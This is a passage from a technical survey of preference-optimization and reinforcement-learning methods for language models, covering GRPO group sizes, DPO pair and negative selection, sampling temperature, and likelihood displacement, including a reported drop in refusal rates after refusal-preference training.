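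Other experiments are less favourable to small groups, though they differ in design from the test of 2-GRPO. In *DiffGate* (2026), cutting GRPO's groups from 16 answers to four lowered accuracy by an average of 1.9 points across four settings. The loss was largest, at 3.3 points, for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on mathematics, where right answers were rare. *Search-E1* (2026) reports a 0.9-point loss from cutting groups from five to three when training a 3B model to answer questions with a search tool. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) tried groups of two, four and eight on a 1.5B model and found that training was most volatile with pairs. Pairs seem to work best when the developer uses the saved compute for more prompts and retunes the learning rate.

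### Why extra answers to one prompt add less and less

*SALT* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used groups of two to 256 rollouts. As the groups grew, two measures of how much independent information their gradients contain levelled off. Subtraction cancels whatever the answers' gradients share, so an extra answer strengthens the update only if its gradient differs from the others in a way that correlates with its reward. Two solutions with different wording can still push the parameters in almost the same direction.

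*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) found something similar with a 4B Nemotron model on GSM8K. The gradients of a group's answers lay mostly along about two directions, whether the group had two answers or eight. The model still learned faster with larger groups, because they gave a better estimate of the difference between the average right answer and the average wrong one. Both results suggest that more answers to the same prompt mainly make one comparison more precise, while a new prompt adds another comparison. A developer with plenty of suitable prompts should usually add a new prompt rather than sample more answers to an existing one.

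### Dealing with uniform groups

DAPO, a variant of GRPO from 2025, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong and samples again until the batch is full. At a 10% pass rate, getting one mixed group takes 11 answers on average with pairs, 14 with groups of eight and 20 with groups of 16. Pairs need the fewest answers, but each mixed pair contains only one wrong answer. At a 1% pass rate, even pairs need about 100 answers, so resampling tends to replace the hardest prompts rather than find correct answers to them.

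A developer can instead give hard prompts more attempts. Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training*, found that on more than 28% of MATH problems, Llama 3.2 3B needed at least eight attempts to produce its first correct answer. Their method, AdaRoll-GRPO, keeps the total number of attempts fixed but chooses the next prompt after seeing each result. It starts by treating every pass rate as equally likely. After $s$ successes and $f$ failures, it estimates the pass rate as $(s+1)/(s+f+2)$, so three failures with no successes lower the estimate from 50% to 20%. It then uses a table computed before training to choose the next prompt. In their example, four questions share 16 attempts. Two questions each produce a right and a wrong answer in two attempts, leaving five attempts for the third question and seven for the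 fourth.

The method improved accuracy in all 42 comparisons, which covered four models, up to four datasets and three versions of GRPO. On MATH, it raised Llama 3.1 8B from 42.6% to 48.6% with ordinary GRPO and from 46.6% to 49.4% with DAPO. The smallest gain was 0.15 points, for a mathematics model on GSM8K. Gains were larger on datasets whose problems varied more in difficulty, as the explanation predicts.

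The table's size grows exponentially with the number of prompts that share a budget. Moradi Kalarde and colleagues give a bound of $N^{2B}$ states for $B$ prompts and $N$ rollouts, which is about 4 billion for four prompts and 16 rollouts. Waiting for each result before choosing the next prompt also makes it harder to generate answers in parallel. The method also changes how much each prompt counts, which may explain some of the improvement.

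Other remedies get a signal from uniform groups without more sampling. DiffGate uses guidance from a teacher model, which provides a signal even when every rollout fails. With this guidance, using smaller groups lowered performance by an average of 1.2 points instead of 1.9. The benefit was greatest early in training, when the model failed most often. On mathematics with groups of four, the 0.6B model reached 11.8% after 25 steps, compared with 7.3% under GRPO.

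*Prism-GRPO* (2026) trains robot controllers and adds a quality score, so that two successes or two failures can still get different rewards. With 512 rollouts per update at every group size, its lead over the version with only right-or-wrong rewards was largest in groups of eight and almost gone in groups of 32. *From Absolute to Relative* (2026) found that GRPO caught up with a ranking-based method once its groups were large enough. Both results support the view that larger groups help GRPO mainly by reducing the number of groups in which every answer gets the same reward.

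### Which answers make a good pair?

DPO usually trains on one pair per prompt, so a developer with several scored answers must choose which two to compare. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of five answers scores on average 2.3 standard deviations above the worst, 1.5 above a random one of the other four, and 0.7 above the runner-up. Many developers take the best and the worst, since a wide gap makes it more likely that the higher-scored answer really is better. But the worst answer may fail in a way that the model hardly ever does, and extreme scores are more likely to be the judge's mistakes.

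Su and colleagues give weak theoretical support for comparing the best answer with the worst. They prove a bound on the size of DPO's gradient that tightens faster if training favours pairs in which the better answer has both a much higher reward and a much higher probability. But the gradient can approach zero without the model having learned much, because it is already small on pairs that the model separates well.

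The theory on rejected answers points to something less extreme. In *Differential Information Distribution* (2025), the chosen answers are ordinary samples from the reference model. For DPO to arrive at a given target policy $\pi^*$, the rejected answers must then follow one particular distribution:

$$\pi_{\text{rej}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi^*(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

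If the target is the best policy from DPO's derivation, this simplifies to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{-r(y)}$. The ideal rejected answers therefore follow the distribution of the model's usual output, tilted toward lower rewards. If rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$ on the Bradley–Terry scale, the tilt lowers the average by $s$ standard deviations without narrowing the spread. With $s = 2$, a typical rejected answer lies two standard deviations below the model's mean reward, but some rejected answers are still quite good.

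*Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reached the same position by experiment. DPO worked best when the rejected answer's reward was about two standard deviations below the prompt's average, and it improved as the chosen answer got better. The agreement is only suggestive, because the chosen answers in the experiments were not ordinary samples. The paper's rule is to reject the worst of five random samples and choose the best of all $n$. However, the worst of five averages only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and reaching two would take the worst of about 30.

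The rule explains why sampling more candidates can help even if the rejected answers are no more extreme. Under the same normal assumption, the best answer averages 1.2 standard deviations above the mean with five candidates, 1.5 with ten, 1.9 with 20 and 2.5 with 100. Each doubling adds a little less than the one before. But DPO does not directly raise the probability of answers missing from its data, a limit that *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also derives. The developer therefore has to sample an excellent answer before training can favour it.

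*BEACON* (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) saves some of this compute by deciding after each sample whether to continue. It treats the rewards as draws from a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread, and updates its estimates as answers arrive. Sampling stops when the expected improvement in the best reward no longer justifies the compute for another answer. With Qwen2.5-7B on AlpacaEval 2, picking the best answer this way took 7.8 samples on average and won 33.5% of comparisons, against 36.0% with a fixed 32 samples. Wan and colleagues also use the method to build preference pairs, though its stopping rule is designed only to find a good chosen answer.

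### Easy and hard negatives

Designers of search engines train them on pages that do not answer the query. A hard negative is a wrong page that the engine could easily mistake for a right one. Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, applied the idea to language models. They trained Mathstral-7B on GSM8K problems with a right answer as the chosen one and four grades of rejected answer:

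- an answer to an unrelated problem;
- an answer to a similar problem;
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at high temperature;
- a wrong answer to the same problem, sampled at a lower temperature, and so closer to what the model normally writes.

The trained model improved with each step up in difficulty. Answers in the first two grades are not real attempts at the problem, so it is more useful to compare the last two. Between those, mistakes that the model is likely to make gave better results, as expected from the earlier comparison of 75 with 9,000.

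A hard negative can have a much lower reward than the chosen answer. In arithmetic, the wrong answers 75 and 9,000 both score 0, so a developer can pick the more plausible one without narrowing the reward gap. In open-ended writing, plausible answers also tend to score well, so the hardest negatives are near misses. Their labels are the least reliable, and by the earlier algebra on overlapping scores, they also do less to raise the chosen answer's probability. This may be why the best rejected answer in chat scores well below average but above the minimum.

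### When every answer to a prompt is poor

GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards skips a prompt that the model always fails, but DPO on a reward model's scores still trains the model to prefer the less bad of two poor answers. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, tested whether such prompts are worth keeping. They measured each prompt's difficulty by the average reward of ten sampled answers, and trained with DPO on the best and worst of five. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

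| Model | Before training | Hardest quarter of prompts | Equal number of easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B (after SFT) | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts helped all three models, but they helped the two weaker ones less than easier prompts did. Adding the hardest quarter of the prompts to the rest gave those two models a third more data but made them slightly worse. For the stronger Llama model, hard prompts helped almost as much as easier ones. Difficulty here depends on the model, so a prompt that is useless at one stage may become useful later.

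Xiao and colleagues tried picking the chosen answer from 20 samples and taking it from a larger model. Neither improved the final result, which suggests that poor chosen answers were not the whole problem. Training from easy prompts to hard ones didn't help either, but keeping only the easiest 30% of prompts did. Prompts with a low average reward may be ones that the reward model judges badly, rather than ones that are hard for the policy. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings agreed with the average-reward measure in more than 85% of the cases checked, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

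### One good answer against many bad ones

Good answers can be expensive to collect, but a model can easily generate worse ones. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2024) therefore pairs each good answer with up to 16 bad ones. The good answer comes from the SFT data. The SFT model writes 32 or 64 answers to the same prompt, and a separate model measures how similar each is in meaning to the good one. The most similar answers may also be good, so Self-Contrast drops them. It draws the negatives at random from the rest and runs DPO on every resulting pair, without a judge.

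Their theory asks how many ordinary pairs this is worth. Let $\sigma_1^2$ be the variance of the gradient from good answers and $\sigma_2^2$ that from bad ones. If the two are independent, the variance of the update is

$$\sigma_1^2 + \frac{\sigma_2^2}{m} \;\text{ with one good answer and } m \text{ bad ones,} \qquad \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}{l} \;\text{ with } l \text{ separate pairs}$$

If bad answers vary three times as much as good ones ($\sigma_2 = 3\sigma_1$), eight negatives are worth 4.7 pairs, and the limit is ten pairs however many negatives are used. If both vary equally, eight negatives are worth 1.8 pairs and the limit is two. Liu and colleagues assume that good answers are much more alike than bad ones. That assumption is reasonable for arithmetic and for refusals of harmful requests, but less so for stories or advice.

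The method was tested on a 7B Mistral model. MT-Bench is a chat test scored out of 10. The win rate is how often a reward model rates the model's answer above the good answer in the dataset. SPIN, an earlier method, uses one of the model's own answers as the negative without filtering.

| Training | MT-Bench, UltraChat data | MT-Bench, Nectar data | Win rate, HH-RLHF data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.90 | 6.78 | 40.0% |
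| DPO on judged pairs | 6.64 | 7.22 | 80.7% |
| SPIN, 1 negative | 6.55 | 7.06 | 78.5% |
| Self-Contrast, 1 negative | 6.75 | 7.28 | 82.3% |
| Self-Contrast, 8 negatives | 6.88 | 7.39 | 83.7% |
| Self-Contrast, 16 negatives | 6.87 | 7.41 | 85.5% |

Training with one filtered negative improved on SPIN by about 0.2 points on MT-Bench and 3.7 points in win rate. Using 16 filtered negatives instead of one added about 0.1 and 3.2 points. This second gain may come partly from extra training, because each negative is paired separately with the good answer, so the model sees that answer 16 times. The lead over DPO on judged pairs also reflects a difference in who wrote the answers, since the judged pairs came from other models.

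If the filter keeps too many answers, some of the negatives are as good as the chosen answer. When Liu and colleagues kept only the least similar sixteenth, nearly all the negatives were worse than the chosen answer, but many were off topic or obviously bad, and the trained model did worse than with a looser filter. They settled on the least similar quarter for the two chat datasets and the least similar three quarters for HH-RLHF.

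A loss can also compare more than two answers at once. Jin and colleagues compared DPO's pairwise loss with one that sets the best answer against all the others at once, and with two that use the full ranking. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after three rounds of training.

| Loss | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.4% | 21.1% |
| One pair (DPO) | 41.4% | 36.4% |
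| Best against all the others | 43.4% | 38.4% |
| Full ranking, as a product of choices (ListMLE) | 49.8% | 38.0% |
| Full ranking, as all pairs (LambdaRank) | 43.8% | 40.3% |

All three alternatives beat DPO on both models, but neither ranking loss was best on both. Longer candidate lists also helped, with diminishing returns. Keeping the answers from earlier rounds helped too. It raised Gemma's raw win rate from 66.6% to 72.5% but its length-corrected rate only from 55.1% to 56.0%, so most of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

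## What does sampling temperature change?

Sampling temperature controls how often a language model picks a token other than the most likely one, so it affects which mistakes appear in the sampled answers and how much those answers differ from each other.

At each step the model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The temperature $T$ divides the logits first:

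$$\pi_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. At $T = 1$ the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of these probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to sum to 1, which changes the gaps between tokens but keeps their order.

| Token | $T = 0.2$ | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 1$ | $T = 1.5$ |
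|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.998 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Second | 0.002 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Third | less than 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

These changes compound over an answer. Suppose an answer contains ten independent choices like this one, and all its other tokens are certain. Two samples then agree on all ten choices 0.2% of the time at $T = 1$, 15% of the time at $T = 0.5$ and 96% of the time at $T = 0.2$.

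High temperatures cause a different problem because vocabularies are large. Suppose the sensible next token has a probability of 0.999, and 1,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.001. Each nonsensical token is very unlikely, but a higher temperature raises the probabilities of all 1,000 at once.

| Temperature | Chance of a nonsensical token at each step | Chance that 200 tokens contain none |
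|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.003% | 99% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 82% |
| 1.2 | 1.0% | 14% |
| 1.5 | 9.1% | less than 1 in 100 million |

Developers can limit the damage with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 95%.

### Other settings that resemble it

DPO's $\beta$ affects how far training on the sampled pairs moves the policy, but unlike the sampling temperature $T$, it doesn't affect which pairs enter the dataset. The two are easy to confuse because the formula for the best policy in DPO's derivation divides the reward by $\beta$, just as the softmax divides the logits by $T$.

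The temperature $\tau$ inside a contrastive loss such as ConSPO's also does not change how answers are sampled. ConSPO uses $\tau = 10$, which would produce gibberish if it were used as a sampling temperature.

The deployment temperature uses the same formula as the sampling temperature, but it applies after training has ended, so it doesn't affect what the model learns. It is often lower than the sampling temperature. Zhao and colleagues, who trained models to reason more briefly, sampled at 1.0 during training and at 0.6 in their tests. Training that only sharpens a model's probabilities could raise its accuracy at $T = 1$, but a lower deployment temperature might give the original model much the same gain without any training. A fair test would compare the original and trained models, each at its best temperature.

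### From identical answers to broken ones

As the temperature approaches zero, the model takes the most likely token at every step. On "What is 47 + 38?" it starts with "8", which has probability 0.50, compared with 0.45 for "7", and continues with "5". All four of the developer's samples are then 85, which is correct, so there are no wrong answers to compare them with. At $T = 1$, however, the model answers wrongly 70% of the time, and its most likely complete answer is 75.

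At moderate temperatures, the samples differ, but their mistakes are still ones the model often makes. At high temperatures, many answers fail because the text becomes incoherent. A judge can easily reject these answers, but training on these comparisons mostly teaches the model to avoid text it would rarely write at an ordinary temperature.

Jin and colleagues tested different sampling temperatures in three rounds of iterative DPO, evaluating the trained models on AlpacaEval 2 with a Llama 3 70B judge. Lowering the temperature improved the results until it reached about 1.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 0.9 for Gemma-2-2B. Below that, the chosen and rejected answers became too similar and the trained models got worse. These thresholds may not apply to DPO alone, because the descriptions of the Mistral experiment name two different losses, DPO and LambdaRank.

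The best temperature also depends on how the developer builds the pairs. In their main experiments, Jin and colleagues drew ten answers per prompt and compared the best with the worst, which can give a usable difference even when most answers are alike. They searched temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2 and chose 0.8 for the same Mistral model. Their GSM8K experiment on hard negatives took its labels from an answer key and used a lower temperature of 0.7 and a higher one of 1.0.

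For InCo-DPO, Wang and colleagues varied the temperature at which Gemma-2-9B continued the stronger model's openings, and they give exact figures. The reward gap is the difference in reward between the chosen and rejected answers.

| Result | $T = 0.5$ | $T = 0.6$ | $T = 0.7$ | $T = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 70.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 70.6% |
| Reward gap | 0.0148 | 0.0153 | 0.0157 | 0.0162 |
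| Average reward | 0.1498 | 0.1498 | 0.1498 | 0.1497 |
| Consistency with the model | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 0.8 widened the reward gap by 9% and made the answers less typical of the model, while their average reward barely changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that low temperatures give too little contrast and high ones produce answers too far from the policy. The reward gaps and consistency scores support this explanation better than the win rates, which span 1.8 points across the table. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 71% has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points.

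For GRPO, the best temperature also depends on the number of samples. Jin and colleagues measured how often Mistral-7B and Mathstral-7B solved GSM8K and MATH problems at several temperatures. Lower temperatures were better for a single attempt, but with more than ten attempts, higher temperatures were more likely to produce at least one right answer. A developer who samples large groups on hard problems can therefore use a higher temperature than one who samples pairs on easy problems.

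### When sampling and training use different temperatures

Sampling temperature can also make reinforcement learning off-policy, even if the model's parameters haven't changed. If a developer samples rollouts at a temperature other than 1 but computes their likelihoods at $T = 1$, the rollouts come from a different distribution than the one used in the update.

The earlier proofs relied on an answer's score, the direction that raises its log-likelihood, averaging to zero over the model's own answers. With a different sampling temperature, it no longer does. For a single token, the average push on the logits is

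$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_T}\big[\nabla_z \log \pi_1(v)\big] = \pi_T - \pi_1$$

In the three-token example, sampling at temperature 0.5 gives pushes of +0.21, −0.13 and −0.08. Imitating those samples makes the most likely token even more likely, whether or not it is correct. Sampling at 1.5 gives pushes of −0.11, +0.05 and +0.06, which flatten the distribution. Either change can compound, because the altered model generates the next batch of samples.

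This matches the results Zhao and colleagues got when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on its own short, correct answers without correcting for temperature. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, the answers became far too short and accuracy fell, sometimes collapsing. At 1.2 and 1.5, the training loss kept rising without converging. Only 1.0 worked, and they recommend it because any other temperature breaks the on-policy assumption. Their runs at 1.0 used top-p sampling with a limit of 0.95, which also alters the distribution, so small departures from on-policy sampling seem tolerable.

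Subtracting the group's average reward partly protects against this drift. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so any push that all the answers share cancels. For single-token answers, the drift disappears, and the update has the same direction as one computed at the sampling temperature. In longer answers, some drift remains after openings that lead to unusually good or bad results, so the temperature mismatch changes the direction of the update as well as its noise. The partial protection may help explain why GRPO-style methods often tolerate temperatures that ruined Zhao and colleagues' imitative training.

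The simplest correction is to compute the likelihoods at the temperature used for sampling. Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR*, tested this with a method that gives different tokens different temperatures. Matching each token's temperature in the update produced better results and steadier training than using one base temperature throughout, particularly early on. With this correction, training improves the model's behavior at the sampling temperature, which may differ from its behavior when deployed.

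The alternative keeps $T = 1$ in the update and corrects for the mismatch with importance weights. Each answer's contribution is multiplied by

$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_1(y \mid x)}{\pi_T(y \mid x)}$$

so answers that the altered temperature produces too often count for less. A token with a probability of 0.10 at $T = 1$ and 0.16 at $T = 1.5$ gets a weight of 0.62. On average, the weights undo the change in temperature exactly, but they add noise.

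*Let It Calm* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measures this noise by the average squared weight and proves that it is lowest at $T = 1$ and grows as the temperature rises or falls from there. In the three-token example, the average is 1.06 at $T = 1.5$ and 1.62 at $T = 0.5$. Token weights multiply, so over 100 such tokens the figures become about 240 and $10^{21}$. Low temperatures are worse here because they almost never sample the rare tokens, and the few that do appear get very large weights to make up for the missing ones. Yang and colleagues therefore cap the weights, a technique called truncated importance sampling. The cap limits the noise but leaves some of the mismatch uncorrected.

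### Lowering the temperature within an answer

Yang and colleagues start each answer at a high temperature and lower it as the model writes. Early tokens often determine the approach to a problem, and later ones carry it out. When they branched a reasoning model's answers at different points, early branches led to more accurate majority votes than late ones. They also found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's next-token entropy fell, on average, as its answers went on. This fall is only a tendency, although they present it as a consequence of information theory. For example, a model that always opens with the same phrase becomes less predictable after that phrase, and their method keeps the temperature at 1 during such openings.

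The temperature of token $t$ is

$$T_t = \max\big(1 + T_{\max} - e^{t/d},\; T_{\min}\big)$$

where $d$ controls how slowly it falls. The default $T_{\max}$ is 1.2, and $T_{\min}$ is 0.1 for the smaller models. Training starts with $d = 25$, so the temperature drops below 1 after about five tokens and reaches 0.1 after about 19. The value of $d$ then grows by 5 with every training step. By step 100, the same two points come at about 96 and 390 tokens. Early in training, the method therefore samples most of a long answer almost deterministically.

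Yang and colleagues compared annealing with fixed temperatures of 0.6, 1.0 and 1.2 while training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math on mathematics problems. Annealing gave higher pass@16 on all three models, but it needed the capped importance weights to keep improving the worst of 16 attempts as well. The advantage shrank when they sampled 16 rollouts per prompt, probably because large groups already contain varied answers. For the 7B model, they raised $T_{\min}$ to 0.8 because very low temperatures led it to write plausible but wrong solutions.

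Annealing also improved majority voting in Qwen2.5 models that had received no further training, so the schedule can produce better answers by itself.

### Mixing several temperatures

Zhuang and colleagues adjust the sampling temperature according to the model's uncertainty. Their method samples at a higher temperature when the entropy of the next-token distribution is high compared with that of recent tokens, and at a lower one otherwise. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with DAPO.

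| Sampling during training | AIME 2024 accuracy | Average of four tests | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.3% | 16.2% | 44.4% |
| Fixed at 1.0 | 18.0% | 23.1% | 51.7% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 17.5% | 24.6% | 53.3% |
| Set by entropy | 23.5% | 26.7% | 40.5% |

The method gained 2.1 points on average over the better fixed temperature, but its pass@256 on AIME 2025 fell below the untrained model's. Zhuang and colleagues attribute the fall to stronger exploration, which spreads probability over more solutions. This explanation is hard to accept, because spreading probability should normally make it easier to find at least one right answer in 256 attempts.

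They also tried drawing the answers to one prompt at several temperatures, so that developers wouldn't have to search for the best one. With a mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4, accuracy on MATH rose about as quickly as with the fastest single temperature and passed it at step 95. Even a mixture of 1.0 with four temperatures between 1.8 and 2.1 matched training at 1.0 alone. When the other four were between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy still reached 51%, compared with 56% for the best single temperature.

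At such temperatures nearly all the answers must be broken, so they provide easy negatives and almost no information about mathematics. When the answer sampled at temperature 1.0 is right, it gets a large positive advantage, and when it is wrong, the group usually contributes nothing to training. Training is then close to imitating the right answers sampled at 1.0, which would explain why it still works.

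Raising the temperature during training gave less consistent results. Increases of 0.1 every 50 steps did about as well as a steady rise, but increases of 0.05 every 25 steps did worse. Both stepped schedules raise the temperature at the same average rate, and the second is closer to a steady rise, so chance may explain some of the difference. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the model needs time to adapt after each increase.

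### Learning the temperature

Two methods from 2026 use rewards to choose the temperature. One of them, TAMPO, from *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026), picks one temperature for each training step from a list of candidates. After each batch, it computes how likely each sampled answer would have been at each candidate temperature. An answer full of unlikely tokens is most likely at a high temperature, and a predictable one at a low temperature. TAMPO then favours the temperatures that make answers with positive advantages likely and avoids those that make answers with negative advantages likely. This requires no extra sampling. But if right answers are usually the more predictable ones, the rule could lower the temperature even when the model needs more variety.

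*Look Inward to Explore Outward* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces IntroLLM, a method that can change the temperature at every token. A small added network uses the model's internal state to determine whether to change the temperature and, if so, samples a new one between 0.6 and 1.5. GRPO trains this network and the language model in alternating updates, using the same advantages for both. Training computes each token's likelihood at the temperature used to sample it, which avoids a mismatch between sampling and training. The network learned to use higher temperatures on harder problems and at words such as "assume" and "consider", and lower ones during calculations.

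Zhou and colleagues compared all these approaches except mixing on two Qwen3 base models, using eight rollouts per prompt. Accuracy is averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, and pass@8 is averaged over three of them.

| Sampling during training | Accuracy, 1.7B | Pass@8, 1.7B | Accuracy, 4B | Pass@8, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.2 | 49.9 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 27.7 | 57.7 | 37.6 | 68.0 |
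| Fixed at 1.0 | 28.9 | 56.1 | 38.5 | 68.4 |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 29.4 | 59.6 | 39.6 | 68.2 |
| Annealed from 1.2 to 0.1 | 29.4 | 59.7 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
| TAMPO | 28.3 | 59.4 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| IntroLLM | 30.5 | 61.8 | 40.9 | 73.5 |

Raising the fixed temperature from 0.6 to 1.2 increased accuracy by 1.6 to 2.0 points. Annealing added less than 0.1 point more. TAMPO did worse than the fixed temperature of 1.2, although Dang and colleagues report that it beat fixed temperatures in their experiments. A developer who has already tried a few fixed values might gain little from either method.

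IntroLLM beat the next-best method by 1.1 and 1.3 points in accuracy, and took about 13% more training time on the smaller model. It also led by 4.3 points in pass@8 on the 4B model, but most of that lead comes from solving only two more problems on AIME and two more on AMC, both small competition sets. Accuracy fell on both models when the network had to choose a new temperature at every token and could not keep the old one.

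Each model in this comparison also used its own temperature method during the tests, so IntroLLM's lead combines what the model learned in training with the benefit of choosing temperatures well while it answers. Testing every trained model at the same temperature would separate the two effects.

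## What can go wrong when a model is trained away from its own answers?

DPO's loss depends only on the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can keep falling while the chosen answer becomes less likely. Separately, the model can concentrate on a few solutions and lose the others, a problem more familiar from reinforcement learning.

### How the chosen answer can lose

Suppose a model has three possible answers and a single adjustable weight $\theta$, with

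$$\pi_\theta(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\theta\, \phi(y)}$$

where $\phi(y)$ is the answer's one feature. The weight starts at zero. A and B differ by 1 in this feature, so one step on A over B with a learning rate of 1 raises $\theta$ to 1.

| Answer | Feature | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, chosen | 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| B, rejected | 0 | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| C, unjudged | 3 | 0.20 | 0.73 |

Answers A and B started out equally likely, and A is now 2.7 times as likely as B. But A's own probability has halved, and the model now usually gives C, an answer no judge has seen. This happened because the update strengthened whatever distinguishes A from B, and C has three times as much of it as A. Similarly, Geng and colleagues' model learned to prefer three bold headings to two and then wrote 81.

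SFT on A would have changed nothing here, because 0.40 is the highest probability that this one weight can give A. A real model has billions of weights, and training can usually raise A's probability by changing them, but a loss on the margin doesn't require that probability to rise.

This is likelihood displacement, and it is often harmless. *Unintentional Unalignment* calls it benign when the answers that gain are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Some displacement is also to be expected. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarizes an argument that DPO inevitably lowers the likelihood of chosen answers. If a developer has already run SFT on those answers, they resemble samples from the reference model, and for such samples

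$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 0$$

Any movement away from the reference model lowers the average log-likelihood of answers sampled from that model. If two good answers start with probability 0.5 each and end at 0.9 and 0.1, their average log-likelihood falls by 0.51, although the model still gives only good answers. Chosen answers that are better than typical samples can still gain likelihood on average, so a fall in their likelihood is not inevitable.

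### From "No" to "Yes"

Displacement can occur even with short answers and small datasets. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin and colleagues trained models to say in one token whether they agreed with a statement, and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows how far the chosen token's probability fell during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preference | Chosen token's probability | Tokens that gained |
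|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and other forms of "no" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", and other forms of "sure" |

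The probability moved to harmless variants when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but much of it could go to the opposite answer when their meanings were similar. This follows from how a model computes a token's logit, which is the dot product of the token's vector with the model's internal state. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the state in the direction of the "No" vector minus the "Never" vector, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points the same way. Because the two words share most of their meaning, the subtraction removes much of what makes "No" negative, and the remainder can point towards "Yes". The difference between the two vectors corresponds to the single feature in the example above.

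For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the model's internal states. If $a$ is the sum of the states along the chosen answer and $b$ the sum along the rejected one, the score is

$$a \cdot b - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

They took five subsets of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained on each separately. The higher a subset's scores, the more the chosen answers' likelihood fell, and on the lowest-scoring pairs it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement, so the model can represent two differently worded answers similarly. Pairs with a much longer rejected answer also tended to score high.

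### Fewer refusals after training to refuse

The most worrying result is that training a model to prefer refusals can make it refuse harmful requests less often. Razin and colleagues had two chat models answer each harmful request from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench twice, then trained each model to prefer refusals. On the training prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on new prompts. The training did not involve helpfulness, so the usual trade-off between safety and usefulness does not explain the drop.

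The models already refused most requests, so for more than 70% of prompts both answers were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. These pairs resemble a pair in which "No" is preferred to "Never". Training only on pairs of two refusals lowered the refusal rate. Training only on pairs in which both answers complied also lowered it, but that is less surprising because the chosen answers were harmful.

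The answers were the models' own samples, so on-policy data does not by itself prevent displacement. The results cover only models of 2 and 8 billion parameters and a narrow dataset, and mixing in varied pairs might make the effect much smaller. A developer who looked only at the loss would not notice the effect.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, first consider the negative gradient alone. As earlier examples showed, pushing against one answer mostly raises the probability of the most likely of the others. It can also lower nearly all the rest. Suppose four possible next tokens have independent logits and probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. One push against the last token, with a learning rate of 1, lowers its probability by less than 0.01, but raises the top token to 0.80 and lowers the middle two to 0.14 and 0.06. Ren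 and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. It is most wasteful when the rejected token was already unlikely, as in many stored datasets.

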